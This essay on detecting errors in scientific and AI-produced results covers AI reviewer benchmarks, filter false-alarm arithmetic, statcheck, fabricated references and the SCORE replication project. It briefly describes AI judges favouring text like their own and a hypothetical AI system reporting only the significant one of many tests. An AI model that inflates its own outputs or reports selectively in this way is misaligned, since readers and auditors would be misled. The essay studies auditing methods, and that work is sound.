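The tests differ most in their errors. Those in SPOT, MathErrataBench and *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* are ones the papers' authors had missed, while experimenters invented the errors in the other tests and decided how hard they would be to find. The models quickly found almost every error in Litvak's first set, so Litvak made the errors subtler. The score of 71 depends partly on how subtle Litvak chose to make them. SPOT also includes duplicated images, which a test based on a paper's text would leave out.

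Scoring rules differ too. Son and colleagues counted every reported issue that was not on their list as false. The K2 Team did not penalise extra reports, which favours models that report a lot. GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 issues per paper, and the other ten models reported between two and seven. GPT-5.6 Sol came second, finding 54.1% of the issues, but it also ran at a lower reasoning setting than Astra, so even within this one test the gap between the two models doesn't measure ability alone.

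Instructions can matter as much as the model. Zubeldia and colleagues ran Claude Code once with a one-sentence request for a referee report and once with detailed instructions. The detailed instructions raised its detection rate in astrophysics from 28.8% to 61.0%. With the short request, it read the paper and replied without writing programs to check the numbers, although it could have done so.

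Medical reviewers caught about 30% of the major errors planted in three medical papers, and GPT-5.5 caught 71% of a different set in psychology. These scores don't show that language models now read better than people, because a fair comparison would have to test both on the same papers and count their false alarms.

### What a filter lets through

Suppose a company has 10,000 AI-written results, of which 100 are wrong, and uses an AI reviewer to decide which ones people see. Suppose the reviewer catches 71% of the errors, like the best system in Litvak's test, and wrongly flags 5% of the sound results. It then flags 566 results, 71 wrong and 495 sound, and passes the other 9,434, of which 29 are wrong.

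About one in eight flagged results is wrong, compared with one in 100 results picked at random, so the filter is clearly useful for finding errors. How much people have to read depends mainly on the false alarm rate, which most tests don't measure. The filter would flag 170 results at a rate of 1% and 1,061 at 10%.

The errors it passes are much harder to find. If people read 300 of the passed results at random, the chance that they find nothing is

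$$\left(1-\frac{29}{9434}\right)^{300} \approx 0.40$$

This assumes that they notice every error they read. If they notice only 30%, like the *BMJ* reviewers, they will find nothing 76% of the time. Even a sample of 300 that contained no errors would be weak evidence that the filter helped. By the rule of three, it would limit the error rate among the passed results to about 1%, which was the error rate before anyone used the filter. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 29 errors, they would need to read more than 900 passed results.

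Those 29 errors are unlikely to be a random selection from the original 100. If the filter never flags omissions, every omission ends up among the passed results. People could carefully read all 566 flagged results and never learn that the AI system leaves things out. This is a strong reason to read some passed results too, even though most of that reading will find no errors. Any error found there is one the filter missed, so it is worth searching for others like it. The answers that Aletheia's verifier rejected needed a random check for the same reason.

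Adding more filters catches more errors but also flags many more sound results. Litvak's eleven systems together caught 93 of 100 errors. If each wrongly flagged 5% of sound results, independently of the others, together they would flag 43% of the sound results. People would have to read about 4,360 results instead of 566 to catch 22 more errors. They would have to read fewer if the systems raised the same false alarms.

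### Blind spots that models share

All eleven models that the K2 Team tested missed the same 72 of the 717 issues. If their misses had been independent, fewer than one issue would have escaped all eleven. The models' errors overlapped, as the nine AI judges' did, so their agreement that a paper is sound is weaker evidence than it appears.

Most of the 72 were minor, and only one was serious. The models did worst at noticing when a paper's prose claimed more than its mathematics supported. For example, one text claimed faster convergence than its analysis proved. Of the 131 issues of this kind, 21 were not found by any model. The auditor in ScientistCrew showed the same weakness when it accepted a claim about "linear classifiers" based on a study of only one such classifier.

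Different models still complement each other to some extent. In the Chicago study, six models together caught 83.3% of the planted errors, nearly 12 percentage points more than the best single model. Litvak found that running the same model three times added nothing, while adding other models helped a lot. Repeated runs did help the older models in SPOT, where o3 found 18.4% of the errors in one attempt and 37.8% in four, because each attempt turned up different ones.

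Omissions may need a different approach, because nothing on the page is wrong. With a checklist of what every paper must state, a reader could look for some of them. Cochrane found that emails reminding human reviewers to use such checklists probably have little or no effect on how complete papers are, but a program can go through the list every time.

Language models may also favour text like their own. Zubeldia and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, which found that models acting as evaluators recognise and prefer their own writing. An AI reviewer with that preference could be too lenient with AI-produced papers, and an AI judge could be too generous to a review written by a related model. To reduce this risk, Zubeldia and colleagues used judges from three companies. The K2 Team used a single OpenAI model as the judge in a test that another OpenAI model won, and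 did not measure whether sharing a developer with the judge had helped the winner.

A model's preference for its own text does not necessarily make it good or bad at finding its own mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 448 of the 713 errors in FLAWS and came last of five models at finding errors, while GPT 5 wrote the other 265 and came first.

### AI reviewers in use

Some conferences have started using AI in peer review while these questions remain open. AAAI, a large AI conference, added AI-written reviews to the human ones for its 2026 meeting, as Xi and colleagues report. ICML has also brought language models into its reviewing, and Nguyen and colleagues call the results of such efforts promising. In economics, the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society have agreed to add assessments from the commercial tool Refine.ink to their journals' submission process, according to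 Litvak. Refine.ink caught 57 of the 100 planted errors and cost about $50 per paper.

Evidence from another conference, ICLR 2026, is less encouraging. According to Hullman's summary, Baumann and colleagues found that AI-written reviews were less varied than human ones, and that authors could game them by having an AI rewrite the paper. With less variety, a second review is less likely to catch what the first one missed. Baumann and colleagues want a moratorium on AI-written reviews until the systems pass rigorous tests.

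Authors who choose to use an AI reviewer seem fairly satisfied. Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview on a public website, where it produced 1,360 reviews of 1,100 papers. Users liked its comments 1.44 times as often as they disliked them, and complained mostly about false alarms and nitpicking. These votes don't measure missed errors, because users vote only on the comments they see.

A filter could also use the number of comments as a rough risk score. On 74 older conference papers, OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 wrote about 22 comments on each weaker paper and 16 on each stronger one. When the researchers compared a weaker paper with a stronger one, the weaker had more comments 83% of the time. But a paper counted as weaker if it had fewer citations, had lower review scores or was not accepted, and these are only stand-ins for quality.

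### Hullman's objection and a possible reply

Hullman argues that builders of AI reviewers too easily slip from integrity filters to epistemic filters. An *integrity filter* looks for signs that a paper is not what it claims to be, such as a fake citation or a number that the paper's own code does not reproduce. An *epistemic filter* judges how valuable the science is from detectable features, such as preregistration or successful replication. Researchers have shown that machines can detect many such features, but not that the features measure good science.

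Replication does not reliably show whether a claim is true. If a new AI method beats its rivals only because some of the test questions were in its training data, the result will replicate every time, even though the claim that the method is better is false. A real improvement may fail to replicate if the test is too small to show it reliably. A similar problem arises when software reruns an analysis in many slightly different ways and reports that 80% of the versions agree. Readers may mistake this for an 80% chance that the claim is true, but the share has no such meaning because nobody drew the versions at random from a defined set.

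Filters also change what researchers do. If a filter rewards preregistration, authors will put more effort into work they can plan in advance and less into exploration. Even a sceptical reviewer will look first at what a filter flags. Hullman does not think leaving the final decision to people is enough, because they tend to rely too much on what a system shows them, especially when short of time.

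Filter builders have a reasonable reply, much of it supplied by Hullman, who asks them to state what a signal is supposed to reveal, what decision it should inform, when it will fail and how authors may adapt to it, but does not call for a ban. A builder can answer by claiming less. A filter that looks for sign errors and unsupported numbers does not assess a paper's value, and its builder can measure how well it works by planting such errors. The builder can also use a flag only to send a result to a human reader, never to reject it, and can publish the kinds of error the filter is known to miss.

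This reply works only to the extent that the planted errors resemble real ones. Litvak concedes that nobody knows how the 100 errors compare with those in ordinary psychology papers, and that the kinds AI systems miss could be the most common or the most important. A builder who chooses which errors to plant is therefore also choosing a proxy for correctness. The builder can test that choice by reading a random sample of the results that passed, because nobody selected the errors in them.

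## Searching everything for a kind of error already known

When a reader finds an error in a random sample and can work out its cause, someone can use that cause to write a test for that kind of error, and a machine can run the test on every result. People then check whether the flagged results contain the error.

Suppose 200 of a million proofs rest on the same misread definition, and a test exists for that error. If the test catches 90% of the faulty proofs and wrongly flags one sound proof in 100,000, it produces about 190 flags, 180 of them correct. If it wrongly flags one sound proof in 1,000, it produces the same 180 correct flags and about 1,000 false alarms. A search for a rare error therefore needs a very low false alarm rate, which is easiest to achieve when the cause is specific enough for a simple program to look for it.

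### Wrong *p*-values, corrupted genes and tortured phrases

Psychologists usually report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (a number that reflects the sample size) and a *p*-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. The first two numbers determine the third, so anyone can check the *p*-value. If a paper reports *t*(28) = 1.90, *p* = .04, the *p*-value is wrong. It should be about .07, which is above the usual .05 threshold for a significant result.

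People first found such mismatches by recalculating published results by hand. García-Berthou and Alcaraz (2004), in *Incongruence between test statistics and P values in medical papers*, found that about 11% of the results they checked in *Nature* and the *BMJ* were inconsistent. In 2011, Marjan Bakker and Jelte Wicherts found errors in about 18% of the results in 281 psychology papers. Sacha Epskamp and Michèle Nuijten then wrote statcheck, a program that extracts the three numbers from a paper and repeats the calculation. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2016), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran it on more than 250,000 *p*-values from eight journals. Half of the papers with results in a form it could read had at least one inconsistent *p*-value, and one in eight had an inconsistency that might have changed a conclusion about significance.

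Statcheck reads only results written in the standard style of the American Psychological Association, and it can flag a correct *p*-value as an error if the authors adjusted it for multiple tests. When Chris Hartgerink posted its reports on about 50,000 papers to the discussion site PubPeer in 2016, the German Psychological Society objected that false alarms could damage researchers' reputations.

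Zeeberg, Riss and colleagues (2004), in *Mistaken identifiers*, describe how they discovered the gene-name errors while testing two new programs, which repeatedly rejected certain genes as unknown. They traced the problem to Excel, which had turned names such as DEC1 into dates. Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, later searched the supplementary spreadsheets of 18 journals for such conversions. They confirmed errors in 704 of the 3,597 papers with gene lists, or about 20%. Knowing the cause also allowed people to prevent new errors. In 2020 the committee that names human genes announced changes to some of the vulnerable names, including MARCH1, which became MARCHF1.

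In 2021, the computer scientists Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov noticed odd wording in journal articles. Some authors had written "counterfeit consciousness" where they evidently meant artificial intelligence. The three suspected that the authors had used software to replace words with synonyms so that plagiarism detectors would not recognise copied text. They called the results "tortured phrases", and a database search for about 30 of them turned up more than 860 publications.

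People who read one of these papers often find more phrases to add to the list, much as each error in adaptive cluster sampling leads readers to its neighbours. But the list can only reveal copying that leaves tortured phrases behind. Someone who disguises a copied text with a modern language model can get natural wording, which the search will miss.

### From one invented reference to 4,046

A recent search of this kind began with a mistake in the researcher's own work. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University had used an AI tool to polish a manuscript, and a few weeks after submission the journal asked about one of the references. *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026) reports that the tool had invented it. Topaz and colleagues then looked for invented references in 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026.

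According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the program retrieved the record for each reference's identifier and compared it with the details in the paper. If the two did not match, and filters had ruled out harmless differences, it searched four databases for the cited work. A reference that appeared in none of them counted as fabricated, while a real paper with the wrong identifier counted as an ordinary error. Topaz told ThePrint, in *1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation* (2026), that the core of the method is this yes-or-no lookup, not an AI's judgement.

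Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* reports that the team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, and that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of those papers. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The sharpest rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the new AI tools would have started to appear. But the team could not establish the cause, and CIDRAP notes that businesses selling fraudulent papers and changes in the database's journal coverage may also have contributed.

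The team checked the system's accuracy and found that 91% of its flags were correct. If that rate holds for all 4,046 references, about 360 of them are not fabricated. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane told Retraction Watch that the check covered 500 records and that the published account lacked considerable detail about the methods (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

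According to Practical Neurology, the audit excluded references without PubMed identifiers, and its validation did not estimate how many fabricated references the system missed. The system could verify 97.1 million of 126 million references, leaving about 29 million unverified. A commenter on the Retraction Watch article tried a much cruder test, searching reference lists for the placeholder names "J. Doe" and "J. Smith" in the same reference, and reported more than 300 suspicious articles. One of them, in a materials science journal outside the audit's scope, reportedly had at least nine invented references.

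A lookup also cannot show whether a real paper supports the claim it is cited for. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, considers inaccurate or biased citations the bigger problem and says researchers are far from being able to detect them. If AI writing tools start taking every reference from a database, the count of fabricated references could fall to zero while misleading citations remain.

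### Asking a language model for any mistake

People can use a language model to search for errors before they have identified a particular cause. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, in 2,500 randomly chosen papers from two AI conferences and a journal. The model then rechecked the mistakes it had flagged and removed flags that looked false. An average of 4.66 flags per paper remained, and only 19 papers had none.

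To find out how many flags were right, the researchers drew 60 papers at random from those with at least one potentially serious flag. They read all 316 flags themselves and confirmed 263, or 83%. Some false alarms came from unusual notation, and others from text-conversion software that lost a square root or the indentation of an algorithm. In a separate test, the checker caught 60% of planted errors. If both rates hold for the whole collection, the average paper contains about 6.5 mistakes (4.66 × 0.83 / 0.60).

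The scan cost less than $0.50 per paper, or under $1,250 in total, but it produced about 11,650 flags. Checking them at 15 minutes each would take one person more than a year and a half of full-time work. Reading only the flags that the model marked as serious would save time but miss some serious mistakes. People considered 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes serious, and the model had marked only 62 of those as serious.

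A general scan of this kind can supply the first example for a more specific search. One paper falsely stated that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices, a kind common in statistics, is always positive semidefinite. A machine could look for the same error in every other paper. Another proof wrongly treated a rule that always picks a single action as if it spread its choices over a continuous range, which invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

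Without human validation, the counts from a scan are hard to interpret. *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) reports an automated analysis of over 37,000 mathematics papers. The system flagged errors in 9.6% of papers in numerical analysis, 6.5% in geometric topology and none of 93 in category theory. The abstract mentions no human check of these flags. The result for category theory could mean that category theorists make fewer mistakes or that the system is worse at detecting them.

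Another scan shows how much work false alarms can create. In November 2026 a widely shared post claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 had helped identify 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. The post described an audit of 50,000 papers, but *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) points out that most of them got only a shallow screening for things like plagiarism and retractions. The 872 errors came from a closer look at 659 papers.

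Durrett's colleague Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, examined a few of the claims. The first concerned a paper's statement that simulations of galaxies matched observations. Torrey thought the wording perhaps generous but supported by evidence, even though he had co-written a paper criticising the same claim. The AI's proposed correction relied heavily on a single calibration that specialists generally avoid. Torrey did not choose the claims at random, so these cases do not give an error rate for the 872. But each took an expert's time, and Durrett concludes that people ended up fixing the AI's errors instead of the AI fixing theirs.

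Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, had better results with a few dozen papers in familiar areas of mathematics. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real. One was in a 2023 paper by Castillo-Ramirez, who had doubted the faulty calculation for some time. This is encouraging, but by the reasoning behind the rule of three, five correct flags out of five show only that at least 55% of such flags are right.

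People can also give the machine a catalogue of known errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, built one to test automatic checkers of AI-written policy studies. By July 2026, the best model caught 99% of the errors in the test's single-error part. That score covers only the kinds of error in the catalogue. To find other kinds, people still have to sample results that pass.

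### When a scan finds fewer errors

In October 2026 MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics, published a scan of papers from arXiv, a site where researchers post work before peer review. The team had GPT-6.1 Sol extract each paper's main theorems and search for counterexamples, then verified the counterexamples and sorted them by severity. A counterexample is relatively easy to check, because a person only has to confirm that it meets the theorem's conditions and contradicts its conclusion. But the search cannot find invalid proofs of true theorems.

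Tim Gehrunger, a member of the team, gives the results in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). The model reported major errors, meaning that a central claim needs reworking, in 39 of 656 papers (5.95%) from January 2025 to July 2026, but in only two of 137 (1.46%) from August and September 2026. If the rate had stayed at 5.95%, the chance of two or fewer would have been about 1%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Less serious problems also became rarer, and the share of papers with no counterexample rose from 36% to 61%.

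Gehrunger thinks some authors had probably already run an AI check and fixed what it found. This fits what colleagues say privately, and over a quarter of arXiv papers in those two months included an acknowledgment of AI use. But Gehrunger adds that recent papers are partly AI-generated, and a model may have more trouble finding errors in an AI-written argument.

These explanations have very different consequences for the papers' readers. Suppose that before August, 10% of papers had a major error and the scan caught 60% of them, for a reported rate of 6%. The reported rate could then have fallen to 1.5% in any of these ways:

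| What changed | Papers with a major error | Share of errors the scan catches | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors fixed errors of every kind | 2.5% | 60% | 1.5% |
| Errors became harder to find | 10% | 15% | 1.5% |
| Authors fixed only errors the scan would catch | 5.5% | 27% | 1.5% |

The last row shows the expected result if three quarters of authors checked their papers with a similar model. The errors that such models detect fall from 6% to 1.5%, but the other 4% remain. The literature has improved, though by much less than the scan suggests, and another scan would miss most of the remaining errors.

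More scanning with the same model cannot show which row is closest to the truth. Researchers could plant the same errors in human-written and AI-written arguments and compare how many the model finds in each. Mathematicians could also closely read a random sample of papers from before and after August in which the model found no counterexample. If errors had only become harder to find, the share of faulty papers in the sample would be higher after August.

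## Replication projects as sampled audits

To find out why MathArena's scan now finds fewer errors, someone would have to read a random sample of papers closely. Social scientists have run audits of this kind on their own literature. In a *replication*, researchers test a published claim again with data the original study did not use. This is one of the most demanding forms of deep study, because re-testing a single claim can take hundreds of participants. A replication project re-tests many claims, in the hope that their failure rate also holds for the papers nobody re-tested.

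One of the largest replication projects is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which began in 2019 with money from DARPA, a US defence research agency. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). They published their main results in three *Nature* papers in April 2026. One covers replications with new data, another covers attempts to reproduce the published numbers from the original data, and the third covers alternative analyses of the original data.

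### From 3,900 papers to 164

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the replications. The organisers drew 3,900 papers at random from 62 journals, stratified by journal and by year of publication from 2009 to 2018. Every paper had to claim a positive result supported by a statistical test. The organisers expected to have the resources for at most 200 replications, so in the first phase they randomly narrowed 3,000 of the papers to 600. In the second phase they kept all of the other 900 eligible, which brought the number of eligible papers to 1,500.

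Up to this point, the remaining papers had been chosen at random. The organisers then had to match each paper with a team that had the right expertise, equipment and time, and at this step, in their words, "random sampling is lost". Teams started replications for 198 papers and completed them for 164. One team had to abandon its approved plan, which required recruiting participants in hotels, when hotels closed in 2020.

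For the replications they completed, the teams used the original materials where they could, and reviewers critiqued each plan before the work began. The typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

By the most common measure, a replication succeeds if it finds a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original. Teams re-tested 274 claims, and 151 of them (55.1%) met this standard. Some papers contributed several claims, so Tyner and colleagues also calculated a rate that gives every paper equal weight. It was 49.3%, with a 95% interval from 43.8% to 54.7%. The rate per claim is higher because papers with more re-tested claims tended to have higher success rates. With papers weighted equally, the replication found no significant effect in 40.4% of cases and a significant effect with the opposite pattern in 9.7%.

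### What the untested papers could hide

The 95% interval accounts for random sampling error, but not for the later narrowing of the sample to papers that were feasible to replicate. No team completed a replication for 1,336 of the 1,500 eligible papers. Without assumptions about those papers, the share of the 1,500 that would replicate could be anywhere from 5% to 94%. The extremes are implausible, but even a modest difference between the tested and untested papers would matter. If the untested papers would replicate 40% of the time, the rate for all 1,500 would be 41%, which is below the reported interval.

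Tyner and colleagues checked for this damage. Psychology made up 25% of the eligible papers but 35% of the completed ones, while the shares of education and political science fell. Replication rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, where teams completed only 13 papers. Chance could easily explain the differences between fields. Weighting each field's rate by its share of the eligible papers gives an overall rate of 49.9%, so the change in field mix hardly affected the result. The rate did not vary significantly by year of publication either. Replications that collected new data succeeded 47.8% of the time, and those that used existing data succeeded 51.4% of the time.

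Comparing the two phases is another way to check whether feasible papers replicate at a different rate from the rest. Teams completed replications for 139 of the 600 papers from the first phase (23%) but only 25 of the 900 from the second (3%), so a large difference should have produced different replication rates in the two phases. The rates were 49.5% and 48.0%. This is somewhat reassuring, but the second rate is based on only 25 papers and has an interval from about 30% to 67%.

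The researchers also reviewed the papers that no team had taken on, separating those that were hard to replicate from those that had no clear barrier except the project's limited capacity. But this kind of review can't show whether the expensive studies would have replicated. Tyner and colleagues concede that it is easy to think of reasons why findings from costly research would be more replicable, less replicable or about the same.

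Auditors of machine results can limit this problem by sampling only as many results as they can finish checking. If they finish 90 of 100, the ten unresolved results widen the range by ten percentage points, compared with 89 in SCORE.

### Thirteen definitions of success

SCORE's researchers applied thirteen measures of success to the replications, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%.

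The measures can give conflicting results for the same pair of studies. Researchers often express the strength of an effect as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In SCORE, the median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications, and the median sample sizes were 206 and 545. The table applies six of the measures to an invented pair of studies with these values.

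| What the measure asks | Typical pair | Papers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Do the two studies combined show a significant effect? | Pass | 74.8% |
| Could the effect be as large as one the original study had a one-in-three chance of detecting? | Pass | 69.3% |
| Is the replication's effect in the range one would predict from the original, allowing for chance in both? | Pass, narrowly | 51.2% |
| Does the replication alone show a significant effect? | Pass | 49.3% |
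| Is the replication's effect inside the original's 95% interval? | Fail | 38.6% |
| Is the original's effect inside the replication's 95% interval? | Fail | 28.6% |

The first measure is generous because it counts the original evidence again, and the organisers had selected only papers with positive results. The last is strict because it treats the original estimate as exact. The original estimate can easily fall outside the narrow interval of a large replication, and a replication that finds a much stronger effect than the original counts as a failure under this measure. The measures also cover different papers, because some need statistics that not every study provides. Only the significance measure worked for all 164 papers, and one measure worked for just 108.

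The choice of measure changed the result by 46 percentage points, about four times the width of the sampling interval. Re-testing more papers would narrow that interval but not the gap between measures. In Koomullil's study of grant records, the choice of human reader also mattered more than which records happened to be sampled.

One replication often can't settle whether a claim holds. *Evaluation of replication success*, a later analysis of the SCORE data, found that none of the measures could reliably classify a single pair of studies in simulations with realistic sample sizes. The analysis also combines each original study with its replication and corrects for bias in the original. The combined estimates were much closer to the replication's effect than to the original's, but they still ruled out an effect of zero in 59.2% to 81.3% of pairs, depending on the method. Some claims that "failed"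 may therefore describe real effects that are much weaker than originally reported.

Auditors should therefore define error before anyone starts reading, and the definition should suit the decision the audit will inform. Someone who needs to know only whether a teaching method helps can check whether the effect is above zero, but an official who has to predict how many pupils it will help needs a measure that compares effect sizes. Auditors should also publish the underlying numbers, as SCORE's researchers did, so that people who prefer another definition can apply it.

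### Missing data and alternative analyses

In the second *Nature* paper, *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) test whether repeating the same analysis on the same data gives the published numbers. They drew a stratified random sample of 600 papers. Authors shared their data for only 144, and the researchers rebuilt the dataset from source data for 38 others. They assessed 143 papers. The numbers matched precisely in 53.6% of these and at least approximately in 73.5%, where an approximate match meant within 15% for effects and within 0.05 for *p*-values.

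The other 457 papers are unresolved, so Miske and colleagues confirmed the numbers in only 105 of the 600, or 17.5%. They got data for more than half of the political science papers and about two fifths of those in economics, but only about 3% of those in education. As a result, political science's share of the tested papers was about twice its share of the original sample.

The 73.5% rate is probably too high for the full 600. The Center for Open Science reports that the numbers matched at least approximately in 91% of papers with shared data and code, but in only 38% of those where the researchers had to rebuild the dataset. Most of the untested papers had neither shared data nor shared code. But an attempt to rebuild a dataset can fail because the paper describes the steps badly, even if its numbers are right, so 38% is not a reliable estimate for the untested papers either.

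The third paper, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues, 2026), examines how much a result depends on who analyses the data. For each of 100 studies, at least five analysts tested one claim using the original data, each choosing their own method. The 457 analysts produced 504 reanalyses, of which 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.

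The analysts agreed less about the size of the effects. Aczel and colleagues converted the effects to Cohen's *d*, which for two groups is the difference between their averages, measured in standard deviations. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original value, and 57% came within 0.20. All of the analysts supported the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims, and a majority did for 80. Analysts who rated their own statistical expertise higher were no more likely to match the original result.

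These figures may also be too favourable, because the researchers left out studies whose data they could not get and studies where a first attempt to repeat the published analysis failed.

A single reanalysis can't settle whether a machine-written data analysis is right. If 100 such results were each reanalysed once by a competent person, and conclusions differed as often as they did in SCORE, about 26 of the reanalyses would reach a different conclusion from the original. Some of these differences would come from mistakes, and others from choices that both analysts could defend. A second independent reanalysis would help show which results depend on such choices.

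### How earlier projects chose their studies

Before SCORE, the best-known project was the Open Science Collaboration's, which published its results in 2015. Volunteers replicated studies from 100 papers that three psychology journals had published in 2008, choosing studies that suited their expertise from a limited pool. Their results matched the originals 39% of the time, according to The New York Times (2026). Davis-Stober (2025), in *How can we make sound replication decisions*, notes that the replications also found systematically smaller effects, but researchers still dispute how severe the replication problem is.

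The organisers of the cancer biology project chose studies by influence. They planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers published between 2010 and 2012. After eight years they had completed 50 experiments from 23 papers, and fewer than half of the results held up. Choosing influential papers makes sense as a way to protect later research from serious mistakes. But the rate covers only prominent work that laboratories managed to repeat, so it is weak evidence about ordinary cancer papers.

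The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, launched in 2018, randomly selected experiments from Brazilian biomedical papers that used one of three common laboratory methods. In 2025 it reported that between 15% and 45% of the experiments replicated, depending on the measure. Because the selection was random, the results represent the papers it covers better than the cancer project's results represent cancer biology. Restricting the methods allowed several laboratories to repeat each experiment, but the results don't show how well work that uses other methods replicates.

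It would be a mistake to rank the fields by these rates, because the projects used different selection rules and different measures of success.

### A systematic error that no single paper shows

These audits showed that original estimates were more often too high than too low, which people could hardly have learned by reading papers one at a time. In SCORE, the replication found a smaller effect than the original in 80% of the papers where the researchers could compare them. If errors in either direction had been equally likely, the figure would have been about 50%.

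A likely cause is that journals prefer significant results. Suppose the true correlation is 0.10 and many teams study it, each with 206 participants. A team's result is significant only if its sample happens to show a correlation of at least about 0.14. If journals publish only the significant results, every published estimate is too high by more than a third. No team made a mistake, so a reader who checked every line of one of these papers would find no error.

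SCORE's organisers added to the drop by re-testing only positive claims. But they found that about 90% of all the results in 200 of the papers were already significant, so most of the selection had happened before the project began.

This is strong evidence that studying a small sample of results in depth can reveal a systematic error in the rest. Even without re-testing a particular social science paper from those years, people now have good reason to expect its effect to be smaller than reported.

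The audits could not show which of the untested papers are wrong. If the rate of 49.3% held for all 3,900 papers, about 2,000 would fail to replicate, but the project identified only about 83 of them. A reader of an untested paper knows only that it has a roughly even chance of replicating, unless [someone can predict which findings will fail]. A failed replication also rarely reveals a cause that a machine could search for, as it could for an inconsistent *p*-value or a tortured phrase.

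Even when teams re-tested a paper, the result does not settle whether its claims are true. Hullman argues that false claims can replicate and true ones can fail to. Tyner and colleagues add that a replication can fail because the new setting differs in a way nobody recognised.

Easier checks do not solve this problem. The Center for Open Science describes an analysis in which Abatayo and colleagues compared the tests of credibility across SCORE and found them only weakly related. Being able to reproduce a paper's numbers is therefore only weak evidence that new data would support its claim.

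### From human papers to machine output

The 49.3% figure describes positive, quantitative claims in fairly prominent journals from 2009 to 2018, so it isn't a valid estimate of how many AI-written results are wrong. It may not even describe the same journals today, because many have since tightened their rules on sharing data and code. Transparent Replications, a project that draws papers at random from top journals, avoids this problem by using recent ones. The figure applies even less to mathematics, where errors in proofs don't depend on who happened to take part in a study.

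The causes of failed replications may carry over to machine-produced results better than the failure rate does. If an AI system runs 20 independent tests of effects that do not exist, the chance that at least one is significant at the usual 5% threshold is 64%. If it then reports only that one, its readers face the same problem as readers of journals, and the system can repeat the process thousands of times a day. Auditors can detect this selective reporting only if the system keeps a record of every test it ran.

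Machine output could also be easier to audit than human papers. A company can require its AI system to save the data and code for every analysis, so auditors would not have to give up on three quarters of their sample as Miske and colleagues did. Where rerunning an analysis costs little, auditors can rerun every one they sample. Drug candidates and new materials still need laboratory tests, and the sample could stop being random if auditors test only the candidates that are feasible to test, as happened in SCORE. Auditors can reduce that risk by setting aside the laboratory budget first and drawing only as many candidates as it will cover, including the expensive ones.

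## Forecasts of which findings will fail, and the case for reading surprises

Risk-based selection works only if someone can tell which results are likely to fail before anyone checks them. Replication projects are a fair test of this ability because people can record their forecasts before the new data exist.

Judging a forecaster requires knowing how often someone would be right by giving the same answer every time. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021), a post on a researcher's blog, gives an extreme example. Only 25% of replications in social psychology had succeeded, so always predicting failure would be right 75% of the time. But that prediction wouldn't help anyone choose what to read, because it treats every study as equally suspect.

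### Experts and prediction markets

Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled prediction-market forecasts for 103 findings in four replication projects. The market forecasts were correct for 73% of the findings. Average answers to a survey taken before trading were correct for 66%, according to a conference poster by Gordon (2019). Between 39% and 62% of the findings in each project replicated, so guessing the same outcome for every finding would have been correct at most 62% of the time in any project.

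A simple formula may capture much of what the traders knew. The statistical model in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (2019) uses features such as a study's sample size, its effect size, and whether it claims a simple effect or an interaction (for example, that a lesson helps girls more than boys). It correctly predicted the outcomes of 71% of the replications in a project it had not been fitted to.

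SCORE, a large replication project, collected expert forecasts for 3,000 papers. One group of experts traded in prediction markets, and another, called repliCATS, discussed each claim before giving probabilities. Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, compared the forecasts with the results of 37 replications. The markets correctly predicted about 73% of the results and repliCATS about 68%. With so few replications, the 95% interval for the markets runs from 57% to 85%. The New York Times reports 132 replications and says the experts were right about three quarters of the time, which would narrow the interval to between 67% and 82%. About half of SCORE's papers replicated, so someone who always guessed the same outcome would be right about half the time.

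Experts can therefore predict failure to some extent, but these tests are easier than screening machine results because about half of the findings in them failed. If only 1% of results are wrong, and a forecaster classifies 73% of both the wrong and the sound results correctly, a reader who picks from those marked as suspect will find errors 2.7 times as often as one who picks at random. But more than 97% of the suspect results will still be sound, and an automatic filter has the same problem.

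### Letting a market choose what to check

In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues used forecasts to decide which studies to replicate. They asked 162 social scientists to trade on whether 41 online experiments published between 2015 and 2018 would replicate. They announced in advance that they would replicate the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the 17 in between.

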